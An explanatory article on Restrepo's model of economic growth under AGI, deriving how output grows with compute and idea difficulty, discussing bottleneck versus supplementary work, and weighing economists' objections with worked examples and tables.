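# Compute growth, idea difficulty and long-run output growth under AGI

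## Economic growth, ideas and computing power

Economic growth is the increase over time in the value of what an economy produces. In the modern era it has depended on people, who do the work and also discover the ideas that make work more productive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow computers to do both. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derived a formula for the long-run growth of such an economy:

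g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

Here g_Y is the growth rate of output (Y), the total value of goods and services produced, and g_Q is the growth rate of compute (Q), the number of computations the economy can perform per unit of time. The idea-difficulty parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For example, if compute grows 30% a year, output grows 60% a year when β is 1 and 40% when β is 3. The formula adapts a theory of growth from the 1990s, in which people do all the research.

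### Growth rates

The growth rates in the formula are continuous. A quantity that grows at a constant continuous rate g is multiplied by e^g each year, where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 2%, it is multiplied by 1.0202, and the difference from an ordinary 2% annual rise is too small to matter. The difference does matter at high rates, since a continuous rate of 40% makes the quantity 49% larger after a year, and a continuous rate of 100% makes it 2.72 times as large.

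The natural logarithm converts a yearly growth factor back into a continuous rate, so something that doubles every year has a continuous rate of ln 2, or about 69%. The "rule of 70" is based on the same number. Under this rule, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) applied the rule to Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, and got a growth rate of 35% a year.

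Economists prefer continuous growth rates because they add exactly when quantities are multiplied. If one quantity grows at 3% and another at 5%, their product grows at 8%. If Z grows at rate g, then Z raised to the power a grows at a × g. Nearly all the algebra of long-run growth consists of these two rules.

### Production, technology and ideas

A production function is an equation that relates output to the quantities of inputs. Restrepo writes it as Y = Z × F, where Y is output and F combines the amounts of every kind of productive work, such as growing food, generating energy and delivering goods. Z is the technology level, which research raises. If Z doubles, the same work yields twice the output.

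The function F has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles the output. Jones defends this assumption by imagining a firm that replicates its factory, with identical land, machines and workers, which should exactly double its output. Trammell and Korinek (2020) make the same argument on a larger scale in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, where they note that a second Earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double world production.

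A second factory needs its own land, machines and workers, but it can use the same blueprint as the first. Economists call ideas non-rival because one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. Jones compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers to have one each, but the spreadsheet's code only has to be written once. Paul Romer built this property into growth theory in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

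Doubling the amount of work alone doubles output, so doubling both work and the technology level quadruples it. Because ideas are non-rival, everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas a fixed stock of machines must be divided among more people as the population grows. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person.

### The idea production function

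The remaining piece is an equation for how fast Z rises, which economists call the idea production function. In Restrepo's version,

growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × R

where R is the research input, meaning the amount of research work that the economy does per year. More research gives faster growth, in proportion. The term Z^(−β) works against it when β is positive. Each doubling of the technology level divides the growth from a given research effort by 2^β, so by 2 if β is 1 and by 8 if β is 3.

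The equation goes back to *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls it the Jones law of motion and raises R to a power, here written p. This power, called the parallelisation exponent, is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Restrepo's equation is the case where p = 1. Many papers use φ = 1 − β in place of β.

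A constant number of researchers cannot keep growth constant under this equation. If β = 1, the technology level Z starts at 1, and R is fixed at the value that makes Z initially grow at 2% a year, then Z gains 0.02 every year. That gain is a shrinking fraction of Z, so the growth rate falls.

| Years elapsed | Technology level with constant research | Its growth rate | Research needed to hold growth at 2% (start = 1) |
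|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 150 | 4 | 0.5% | 20 |
| 350 | 8 | 0.25% | 1,097 |

In this example, technology keeps improving without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero. A larger β makes the rate fall faster, and with β = 3 it would be down to 0.5% after 50 years. The last column shows the research effort that would have kept growth at 2%. That effort has to grow by 2% a year.

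### Jones's result

The general rule follows in two steps. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, and look for a path on which technology also grows at a constant rate, g_Z. The left-hand side of the idea production function is then constant, so the right-hand side, Z^(−β) × R, must be constant too. By the rules for products and powers, its growth rate is −β × g_Z + n. Setting this to zero gives

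g_Z = n/β

In the long run, technology grows at the rate n/β, where n is the growth rate of the research workforce (with duplication of effort, the rate is pn/β). The size of the workforce does not affect this rate. The growth path is stable because if technology grows faster than n/β, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than n/β, growth speeds up.

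Jones proposed the theory to fix a flaw in earlier models of research and growth. Those models in effect set β to zero, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, because research effort has risen many times over while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. Economists call theories of this type semi-endogenous because deliberate research within the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

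Raising research effort once, without making it grow faster forever, has what economists call a level effect. If a country doubles the share of its people who do research, technology at first grows twice as fast, but growth then gradually returns to n/β. The level of technology ends up 2^(1/β) times what it would otherwise have been, which is 26% higher if β is 3. Jones calculated in 2021 that an economy growing at 2%, with a long-run rate of 1%, needs 14 years to close half the gap between the two rates if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1 and about two centuries if β is 0.2.

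Because transitions are slow, the theory is consistent with population growth explaining rather little of past growth. Jones divided the roughly 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s among its sources and attributed only 0.3 percentage points to population growth. The rising share of people in research contributed 0.7 points, education 0.5, better allocation of talent and resources 0.3 and higher employment 0.2. The accounting is rough, and the split between population and research intensity depends on a value he assumed for the returns to research. Still, every source other than population growth has an upper limit. For example, lifespan limits years of schooling, and the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%.

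Some economists explain the same facts without a positive β. A later version of the survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023) describes models in which experiments must be done in sequence, so adding researchers can only push growth towards a fixed maximum. In other models, faster innovation shortens the time inventors have to profit from their inventions, and investment in research falls too far for growth to accelerate. If either account is right, a large increase in research effort could raise growth much less than the semi-endogenous theory implies. Restrepo's formula is based on the semi-endogenous theory.

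### Higher, accelerating and infinite growth

Writers on AI and growth often use "explosion" or "singularity" for different paths of output. The mildest is a one-time rise to a higher constant growth rate. Trammell and Korinek give the example of the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Restrepo's formula also describes this type of path, because output grows at a constant rate if compute does, however high that rate is.

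Under accelerating growth, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type I" growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The older models with β = 0 produce it whenever the number of researchers grows. If technology initially grows at 2% a year and the number of researchers also grows at 2% a year, technology growth reaches 5.4% a year after 50 years and 14.8% after 100.

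A "Type II" explosion, in the same authors' terms, is a path on which output becomes infinite at a finite date. It requires growth to accelerate so much that each doubling takes a fraction of the time of the one before. With a constant number of researchers, this happens if β is negative, meaning that past discoveries make further proportional gains easier. If β = −1 and the initial growth rate is again 2%, the technology level doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 50 years, so the technology level passes every finite value before year 50.

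The term "explosive growth" covers both accelerating growth and output that becomes infinite at a finite date. Predictions of a "singularity" can refer to either. Aghion and colleagues read the computer scientist Vernor Vinge as predicting infinite output at a finite date, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, as predicting acceleration. No physical economy can reach infinite output, or even grow exponentially forever. Trammell and Korinek treat these paths as approximations of how an economy might grow for some time, until land, energy or another scarce resource limits it.

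Output growing at a constant rate can still outpace accelerating growth for more than a century. At a steady 40% a year, output doubles every 21 months. The accelerating path above, which starts at 2%, takes 150 years to reach that rate. Restrepo concluded that AGI need not cause a growth explosion, because an explosion would require an exploding amount of compute. This conclusion assumes that compute growth doesn't depend on output, which leaves out the possibility that rising output pays for ever faster growth in compute.

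### Compute as the growing research input

Jones's theory already contains a formula of the same shape as Restrepo's. If the number of production workers also grows at rate n, total output grows at n from the additional workers and at n/β from better technology:

g_Y = n × (1 + 1/β)

Replacing n with g_Q gives Restrepo's formula. What AGI changes is the input that grows.

Without AGI, few things could fill that role. Jones argued that improving researchers through education cannot substitute for increasing their number, because education has only a level effect. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and every researcher gets 20 years of it, researchers are better by a constant amount but do not keep improving. Population, by contrast, can grow exponentially for as long as the birth rate allows, because people reproduce in proportion to their number.

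Compute can also grow exponentially, but more of it helps research only to the extent that computers can do research. AGI in Restrepo's model means knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with some finite amount of compute, though some tasks may need so much that using people remains cheaper. The total amount of each kind of scientific work is the amount people do plus the amount computers do, which equals the compute devoted to that work divided by the compute needed per unit. Once compute is abundant enough, the human share of every essential research task becomes negligible. The research input R then grows at g_Q, and technology grows at g_Q/β.

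Replacing people with compute as the growing input also changes how fast output per person grows. When the number of workers grows, the output they add has to support them, so output per person grows only at n/β. Compute does not consume a share of output the way people do. With a constant population, output per person would grow at the full rate g_Q(1 + 1/β), and Restrepo finds that growth could continue even if the population shrank.

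Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing capacity of that stock had doubled about every ten months over the preceding six years, a continuous growth rate of 83% a year. By comparison, Jones put labour force growth at 1% in his accounting for the United States.

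## Why output grows at the rate of compute once AI can do all essential work

In Restrepo's formula, output grows at g_Q because computers do more work, and at a further g_Q/β because research makes that work more productive. Without research, the technology level never changes, so only the first effect remains. Output then ends up growing at the same rate as compute, provided that AI can do all the essential work and compute keeps expanding.

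### Tasks, people and computers

Restrepo divides production into a long list of tasks. People can do each task, and so can computers once someone has worked out how. The amount of work done on a task is

X = L + q/α

where L is the human labour on the task, q is the compute used on it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If α is 4, then 10 workers and 20 units of compute together do 15 units of work. If nobody knows how to automate a task, α is infinite and compute adds nothing.

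Labour and compute are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks can combine in many ways. Output is Y = F(X₁, X₂, …), where more of any task raises output, returns to each task diminish, and F has constant returns to scale. The economy has Q units of compute to divide among the tasks and a fixed number of people with each skill. Each skill suits only certain tasks. Competitive markets allocate compute and people to maximise output.

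### The two premises

Premise 1 is that the economy develops AGI. For every task, α becomes finite by some date and then settles at a constant positive value. For physical work, Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines, and he reinterprets compute as a combination of computing power and energy.

A finite α can still be very large. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement, which people find easy, need far more computation than reasoning. With compute growing at a continuous 20% a year, computers take over the cognitive work after about 12 years, but the physical work stays human for 92. Bara's inputs are rough guesses. If compute grew at 83% a year, the recent growth rate of Nvidia's AI computing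 capacity, the physical work would stay human for about 22 years.

Premise 2 is that compute is finite at every date but grows without bound. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007, can perform about 10²¹ now, and may eventually reach a ceiling near 10⁵⁴. Compute growing at 83% a year would reach that ceiling in only about 92 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) makes a similar point about energy. The time until exponential growth uses up a resource is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so raising the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year cuts that time to about a fifth.

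A ceiling on compute does not by itself defeat the argument, because Restrepo's results only need compute to become large enough, but it does mean that growth at a constant rate can only be temporary. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that compute will keep growing exponentially, because chip progress has slowed.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

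The result depends on a distinction between two kinds of work. A task is a **bottleneck** if, on every path where output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or its marginal product does too. The marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of the work, which in a competitive market is also its price. Any other task is **supplementary**, meaning that output can grow without limit while both the amount of the work and its marginal product stay below some ceiling.

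Suppose output is √(X₁ × X₂) and the second task stays fixed at 10 units. As X₁ rises from 10 to 1,000, output rises from 10 to 100, and the marginal product of the second task rises from 0.5 to 5. That marginal product would keep rising as long as X₁ did, so the second task is a bottleneck.

Now suppose output is X₁ + X₁X₂/(X₁ + X₂). With X₂ fixed at 10, the second term approaches 10 as X₁ grows. The marginal product of the second task never rises above 1, so that task is supplementary.

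The formal definition of a bottleneck also covers some work that isn't needed for growth. If output is (√X₁ + √X₂)², it can grow without limit even if nobody does the second task. But if X₂ is fixed at some positive amount, its marginal product keeps rising as X₁ grows, which makes the second task a bottleneck. Benzell and Fradkin miss this case in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast on the paper. Benzell suggests that work is supplementary whenever tasks replace one another more easily than in √(X₁ × X₂), but the tasks in this example do, and the second is still a bottleneck.

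Fradkin reports that when Restrepo presented the paper at a conference, one of the main comments was that he should rename "bottleneck". Most people there took a bottleneck to be a small step in a process that AI cannot do, but in Restrepo's sense, AI may be very good at a bottleneck task. In a July draft of *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also called supplementary work "accessory", and his discussants kept that word.

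Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, logistics, science and national security. Energy fits the definition well because nearly every task uses it. If technology doesn't change, each unit of output needs some minimum amount of energy, so output cannot grow without limit if the energy supply is fixed.

Food is harder to classify. Restrepo argues that it is difficult to imagine an economy that keeps growing without food, but a task can be vital without needing to expand. If the population is constant and well fed, food production could stay the same while the rest of the economy grew, and nobody would pay ever higher prices for an extra meal. Benzell and Fradkin note that work cannot be a bottleneck once people have had enough of what it produces. Food could therefore be supplementary under the formal definition. If AI can produce food, this doesn't affect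 the growth result, because the classification only matters for tasks that stay human.

Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include hospitality and the arts. He argues that people value them but would not see a reduction in their supply as a crisis. However, the definition is based on price. If the number of waiters and musicians stayed fixed while everyone got richer, and customers bid up their pay without limit, hospitality and music would be bottlenecks, however unimportant they seem. Restrepo accepts that the boundary between bottleneck and supplementary work depends on the preferences of future people.

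### Why AI ends up doing all bottleneck work

Proposition 1 in Restrepo's paper is that the economy eventually uses compute for every bottleneck task, though people alone may still do some supplementary work. The first step of the proof is to show that output grows without limit. If the economy split its compute equally among all tasks, which it could always do, computers alone would produce a constant multiple of Q because of constant returns to scale. An efficient economy produces at least this much, so its output also grows without limit.

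Next, suppose that only people do some bottleneck task. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of work is limited, and by the definition of a bottleneck, the marginal product of that work rises without limit. Using a computer instead of a person means losing the output that α units of compute would have produced elsewhere. This loss does not rise, because the value of an extra unit of compute stays the same or falls as compute becomes abundant. At some point the marginal product exceeds the loss, and the economy gains by moving compute to the task.

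The proposition can hold despite its apparent conflict with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that countries gain from specialising in what they do relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. In his conference slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo considers an economy where AI makes the bread and people make the wine. Bread output would grow with compute, while wine output would stay limited by the number of people. If both are bottlenecks, an extra bottle of wine would eventually be worth so many loaves that AI should make wine too.

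Ricardo's theory allows for this. With two countries and two goods, it implies only that at least one country specialises. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and the small country specialises. In the AGI economy, people are like the small country. Comparative advantage still determines which tasks they do, since they work where their labour saves the most compute.

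### Output as a sum of compute and labour

Once computers do some of every task, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. Consider the case where all work is a bottleneck. One unit of labour on a task does the same work as α units of compute, so the effective resources on that task, measured in compute, are

E = q + αL

and the amount of work is X = E/α. Adding up over all tasks, total effective resources equal Q plus the compute that human labour replaces. The economy's problem is now just to divide this total among the tasks. If the total doubles and the economy keeps the same proportions, every X doubles, and constant returns to scale imply that output doubles too. The largest possible output is therefore proportional to the total:

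Y = A × (Q + sum of αL over all tasks)

where A is a constant that depends on F and on the values of α.

It remains to assign people to tasks. Output is highest if everyone does the task with the largest α among those that their skill allows. Restrepo calls this largest α the compute-equivalent units of the skill. If H is the sum of these units over all workers, then

Y = A(Q + H)

This is Proposition 2 for the case without supplementary work. Compute and labour add up, even if the tasks themselves multiply together in F. Since H is constant, the growth rate of output is

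g_Y = g_Q × Q/(Q + H)

which approaches g_Q as Q becomes much larger than H. Proposition 3 is that output grows at the rate of compute in the long run.

Supplementary work that people still do adds a bounded term to output. Such work stays with people only if their marginal product is lower than the value of the compute needed to replace them, so the term is always smaller than A times the compute-equivalent units of the people involved. A bounded term does not affect the long-run growth rate when the rest of output grows without limit.

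How soon growth would approach g_Q depends on H, which is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain. Eight billion people would then be equivalent to roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations per second, which is 100,000 to 10 million times his figure for current compute. The gap is much smaller if Trammell and Korinek are right that Nvidia's chips could run 10 million virtual researchers, since the world's population is only 800 times that number.

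### An example with two tasks

Suppose output is √(X₁ × X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done on two tasks. There are ten workers, each able to do either task. Matching one unit of human labour takes 1 unit of compute on the first task and 4 on the second. Without compute, five workers do each task and output is 5.

If computers can do only the first task, all ten workers move to the second once Q reaches 10. Output is then √(10Q), which grows at half the rate of compute because compute adds only to the first task, while the labor on the second stays fixed at ten workers.

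If computers can do both tasks, nothing changes until Q reaches 40, because compute is still more useful on the first task. Beyond that point, the economy spreads its compute across both. The ten workers stay on the second task, where each saves 4 units of compute, so total effective resources are Q + 40. Output is highest when each task gets half of the total. The amounts of work are then (Q + 40)/2 on the first task and (Q + 40)/8 on the second, and the square root of their product is

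Y = (Q + 40)/4

so A is 1/4 and H is 40.

| Compute (Q) | Output if only people can do task 2 | Growth relative to compute | Output if AI can do both tasks | Growth relative to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 50% |
| 160 | 40 | 50% | 50 | 80% |
| 360 | 60 | 50% | 100 | 90% |
| 3,960 | 199 | 50% | 1,000 | 99% |

At Q = 360, for example, the economy uses 200 units of compute on the first task and 160 on the second. The 160 units do the work of 40 people, so the second task gets 50 units of work in total. Each worker's wage stays at the value of the compute they save, which is 1 unit of output here, so labour's share of income falls towards zero as output grows.

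### Work that people value because a human does it

Thompson and colleagues object that for some tasks no amount of compute can replace a person. Sport is their main example, because its value comes from human struggle and achievement. A robot that ran faster than any sprinter would not be a substitute for the sprinters in an Olympic final.

Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked that touch. If people do prefer human contact, α is higher but still finite. This is a reasonable answer for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but it does not work for sport, where the audience is paying to watch a person.

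In his slides, Restrepo gives a different answer for sport and the arts. He doubts that anything valued for cultural reasons can be a bottleneck, and points out that human performers would have to compete with AI-generated entertainment. This answer means giving up Premise 1 for such work and assuming instead that the work is supplementary. If so, growth still approaches g_Q. Otherwise, the effect on growth depends on how much people spend on the work. For example, if people always spent a fifth of their income on services that only humans could provide, and the supply was fixed, output would grow at 80% of the rate of compute.

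Experiments on whether people pay more for human work have had mixed results. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some games were designed by people working with an AI coding agent and others by AI alone. In the study where the same people designed and bought games, buyers were willing to pay $0.47 on average for the AI's games and $0.37 for those people designed with the agent. Across the experiment, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, which is not a significant difference. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that the result may not extend to music or books, where a few stars dominate, or to cases where buyers know the producer.

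The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, reports a different result for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21%. People seem to care more about who made an artwork than about who made a one-minute game. But both experiments measure what people pay today, and a bottleneck requires a price that keeps rising as output grows.

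*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a different case for human work. It argues that if AI labour expands without a matching expansion of human oversight, much of what AI produces will look valuable but won't be, and will damage the capital stock. Human verification would then be a bottleneck. Under Premise 1, though, AI can do the checking too, given enough compute. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI could ever check its own work reliably.

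### A weaker definition of AGI

Thompson and colleagues do not think their objection is fatal, because growth may not require AI to do every task. They give an example in which all tasks are imperfect substitutes, but the marginal product of each has an upper limit. Any single task can then drive unlimited growth while the others stay fixed. They propose defining AGI as the ability to do some set of tasks with finite compute, where expanding all the tasks in that set is enough for output to grow without limit.

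This definition is enough for unlimited growth but not for growth at the rate of compute. In the two-task example, √(10Q) has no upper limit, so the definition is satisfied even when only people can do the second task, but output grows at only half the rate of compute. For Proposition 3 to hold, the definition must also require that the marginal products of the remaining human tasks stay bounded, as they do in the discussants' example. Then output approaches a constant multiple of compute plus a bounded human contribution, even if AI does not replace athletes.

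### Demand that shifts as people grow rich

The function F describes people's preferences as well as production, because it converts work into goods and then into the value people get from them. Thompson and colleagues argue that constant returns to scale may hold for production but fail for preferences. With constant returns, people who became twice as rich would buy twice as much of everything at the same prices, but richer people spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare, entertainment and education.

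This shift has been large in the past. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Imas cites a study in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri found that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. He expects that as AI makes other goods cheap, people will spend a growing share of their income on services whose value depends on the person providing them, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. If that share kept rising and the supply of human labour didn't, output growth would fall further and further below g_Q.

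Philip Trammell disputes this forecast in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago, who might have predicted that automation would give people all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted, and that they would then spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share of spending on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same in future, though he thinks it could go either way. His argument makes Proposition 3 more plausible, but it depends on new automated goods continuing to appear, which they would not in an economy without research.

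Thompson and colleagues mention other ways constant returns could fail. People may eventually want no more of a good. Some goods, such as a house in the best part of town, are valuable because other people lack them, and more compute cannot provide them to everyone. People may also want fulfilling work for its own sake, which full automation would take away. Restrepo allows future preferences to determine which work is a bottleneck, but in his model preferences do not change as people get richer.

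### Land, minerals and energy

The usual argument for constant returns imagines a second Earth, which would also double the supply of land and minerals, but Restrepo's production function includes only labour and compute. Thompson and colleagues argue that scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth after AGI. A fixed input has the same effect as a task that only people can do. For example, if output were the square root of the product of compute and a fixed amount of land, it would grow at half the rate of compute. Thompson and colleagues write that AI would have to replace the use of materials, space and energy, as well as labour, to restore Restrepo's result.

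Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land, energy and other limiting factors, and that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce factors would still rise. The second point may well be right, but it does not address the growth rate, since landowners can get richer while land holds back output.

Whether fixed land becomes a bottleneck depends partly on how people's spending changes as automated goods get cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) analyses an economy with automated goods and a good in fixed supply. If people spend less in total on automated goods as prices fall, they use the savings to bid up the price of the fixed good. If they buy so much more that their total spending on automated goods rises, they have less left to spend on the fixed good.

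*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better mining technology would make enough copper available for solar power to increase world energy use 100-fold. However, at the 15% annual growth that Nachtrieb and Smith consider possible for electricity, a 100-fold increase would take only about 31 years. More efficient chips could let compute grow faster than energy use, but physical production also needs energy.

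## Deriving the growth formula when compute also does research

Restrepo extends his model to work out how much research adds to growth once AI can do it. He adds scientific tasks, which compete with production for the same compute.

People and computers can both do the scientific tasks, and α is again the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. A function G combines these tasks into the research input R, just as F combines productive work into output. The research input then raises the technology level through the idea production function:

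growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × R

### The added premises

The growth formula needs five premises in addition to the model of production:

- AI can do all research work. For every scientific task, α settles at some finite value. This is Premise 1′.
- Compute grows exponentially at a constant rate, g_Q. This is Premise 2′.
- A fixed share of compute, λ, goes to research, and the rest goes to production.
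- The idea-difficulty parameter β is positive and constant.
- Ideas raise the technology level Z, but they increase neither the supply of compute nor the efficiency with which AI uses it.

Restrepo also assumes that every task, scientific or productive, is a bottleneck. G has constant returns to scale, which rules out duplicated effort, so the parallelisation exponent p is 1.

Premise 2′ is stronger than the compute premise in the model without research, which required only that compute grow without an upper limit. A constant long-run growth rate requires compute to grow at a constant rate.

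### Solving for the technology level

Once computers do some of every productive task, output is a constant times the sum of compute and the compute that human labour saves. The proof relies on constant returns to scale, which G also has, so the research input takes the same form. Human scientists matter less and less as compute grows, and the research input approaches BλQ. Here λQ is the compute devoted to research, and B is a constant that converts it into research. The idea production function becomes

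growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × BλQ

The technology level appears on both sides, but the substitution u = Z^β removes this difficulty. Raising a quantity to the power β multiplies its growth rate by β, so

growth rate of u = β × BλQ / u

A growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the level. Multiplying both sides by u therefore gives

yearly increase in u = βBλQ

The right-hand side now contains only compute and constants. This makes u a running total of research compute, to which each unit adds βB, whether it is used early or late. Ideas get harder to find because Z is only the 1/β power of this total. If β is 3, the economy has to double its cumulative research compute to raise the technology level by 26%, and multiply it by eight to double the technology level.

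When compute grows exponentially, adding up the yearly increases gives

u = (βBλ/g_Q) × Q + κ

where κ is a constant that depends on the initial technology level. Restrepo's full solution has one more term, for human scientists, which grows in proportion to time. Exponential growth eventually dwarfs both of these terms, so u ends up growing at the same rate as compute. Since Z is u to the power 1/β,

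g_Z = g_Q/β

Total research compute grows as fast as compute itself because most of it is recent. If compute grows at 30% a year, half of all the research compute in history was used in the last 2.3 years, so the total doubles every 2.3 years. With β = 3, each doubling raises the technology level by 26%, or about 10% a year.

The same running total shows why compute has to grow exponentially. If compute started near zero and rose by the same amount every year, total research compute would grow with the square of time, and technology growth after t years would be 2/(βt). With β = 3, that is 6.7% a year after 10 years and 1.3% a year after 50.

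### Two channels from compute to output

Production uses the other 1 − λ of compute. In the long run, output is

Y = Z × A(1 − λ)Q

where A is the constant that converts compute into output at a given technology level. The growth rates of Z and Q add, and A and 1 − λ don't change, so

g_Y = g_Q + g_Q/β = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

This is Restrepo's Proposition 10. The first term comes from more compute in production, and the second from each unit of that compute becoming more productive.

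If compute grows at 30% a year and β is 3 (roughly Jones's figure for the whole US economy), technology grows at 10% a year and output at 40%. Over ten years, compute increases 20-fold, technology 2.7-fold and output 55-fold.

The two channels together give increasing returns to compute. If two economies grow at the same rate but one has always had twice as much compute, the one with more compute uses twice as much in production, and each unit produces 26% more because its total research is also twice as large. Its output is therefore 2.52 times as large. In general, long-run output is proportional to Q^(1 + 1/β).

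The channels differ in how quickly they respond to changes in compute. If compute stopped growing in the example, output growth would drop from 40% to 10% at once, because production would stop gaining compute. Research would continue with a constant amount of compute, so technology would still improve, but its growth rate would fall to 5% after 3.3 years and to 2.5% after ten.

The same kind of multiplier appears in models of AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. More compute helps directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. The combined multiplier is 1 + p/β, which is the same as Restrepo's when p is 1. Halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in task length. If human researchers also contribute to algorithms and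 their number keeps growing as before, the same halving would reduce growth in task length by about 45%.

Duplicated effort would weaken only the research channel. If p were 0.5 in the running example, technology would grow at 5% and output at 35%.

### The path to the long-run growth rate

Restrepo states only the growth rates that the economy approaches in the long run. The path towards them follows from his equations by algebra. The growth rate of technology is g_Z = Z^(−β) × BλQ, and applying the rules for products and powers to this expression gives

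growth rate of g_Z = g_Q − β × g_Z

When technology grows slowly, the second term is small, and g_Z itself grows at nearly the rate of compute. As technology growth rises, ideas get harder to find more quickly. The increase stops when g_Z reaches g_Q/β. The result is a logistic curve, the S-shape that also describes a population growing until it fills the available space:

g_Z = (g_Q/β) / (1 + c × e^(−g_Q × t))

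The constant c depends on the starting point. It equals the long-run growth rate divided by the initial one, minus 1.

Suppose technology in the running example initially grows at 1% a year. With β = 3, human research would sustain this rate if the number of researchers grew at 3% a year. Jones reports that research employment in the OECD countries, China and Russia combined grew at 3.0% a year between 2003 and 2018. Compute then takes over as the research input, with a growth rate ten times as high, so c is 9.

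| Years elapsed | Technology growth | Output growth | Technology level (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 6.9% | 36.9% | 1.43 |
| 15 | 9.1% | 39.1% | 2.15 |
| 20 | 9.8% | 39.8% | 3.46 |
| 30 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 9.33 |

Technology growth reaches 5% after about 7 years and 9% after about 15, then levels off near 10%. It rises fastest when it is at 5%, gaining 0.75 percentage points a year. It stays near 10% for as long as compute keeps growing at 30% a year.

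The example assumes that computers do almost all production and research from the start. If human scientists still did much of the research at first, the research input would grow more slowly than compute, and technology growth would take longer to rise.

Jones derived a formula for the time a semi-endogenous economy needs to close half the gap between its current growth rate and its long-run rate. In the example, growth has to rise from 1% to 5.5%, and the formula gives 8 years, which matches the logistic curve. The time is short because the research input grows at 30% a year. If it grew at 3%, an economy that started at a tenth of its long-run rate would need 80 years to close half the gap.

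Technology growth could also start above its long-run rate and fall toward it. Whether it does depends on how AGI arrives. Restrepo describes two extreme cases. In the first, people know how to automate a task long before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, so computers take over gradually. In the second, compute is plentiful, and computers take over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it.

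He uses these cases to study wages, but they matter for research too. If the last essential research task became automatable when compute was already plentiful, the research input could jump. In the running example, a 100-fold overnight jump would raise technology growth from 1% to 100% a year. Growth would then fall to 30% after one year, 12.5% after five and 10.5% after ten. The technology level would end up 4.6 times as high as without the jump, but its long-run growth rate would be the same. An observer in the first year could easily mistake the jump for the start of explosive growth.

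Growth in this model always approaches its long-run rate smoothly, from above or below. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) shows that in a richer semi-endogenous model, growth goes through cycles instead of settling down if existing knowledge makes new ideas hard enough to find. Growth is stable under that paper's baseline parameters.

### If ideas also make AI more efficient

The premise that ideas don't improve AI itself is a strong one, given how AI has progressed. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, and that more efficient hardware contributed a further factor of 45. Restrepo includes hardware progress in g_Q, which he takes as given. Algorithms can improve in his model, but only until each α reaches its final value.

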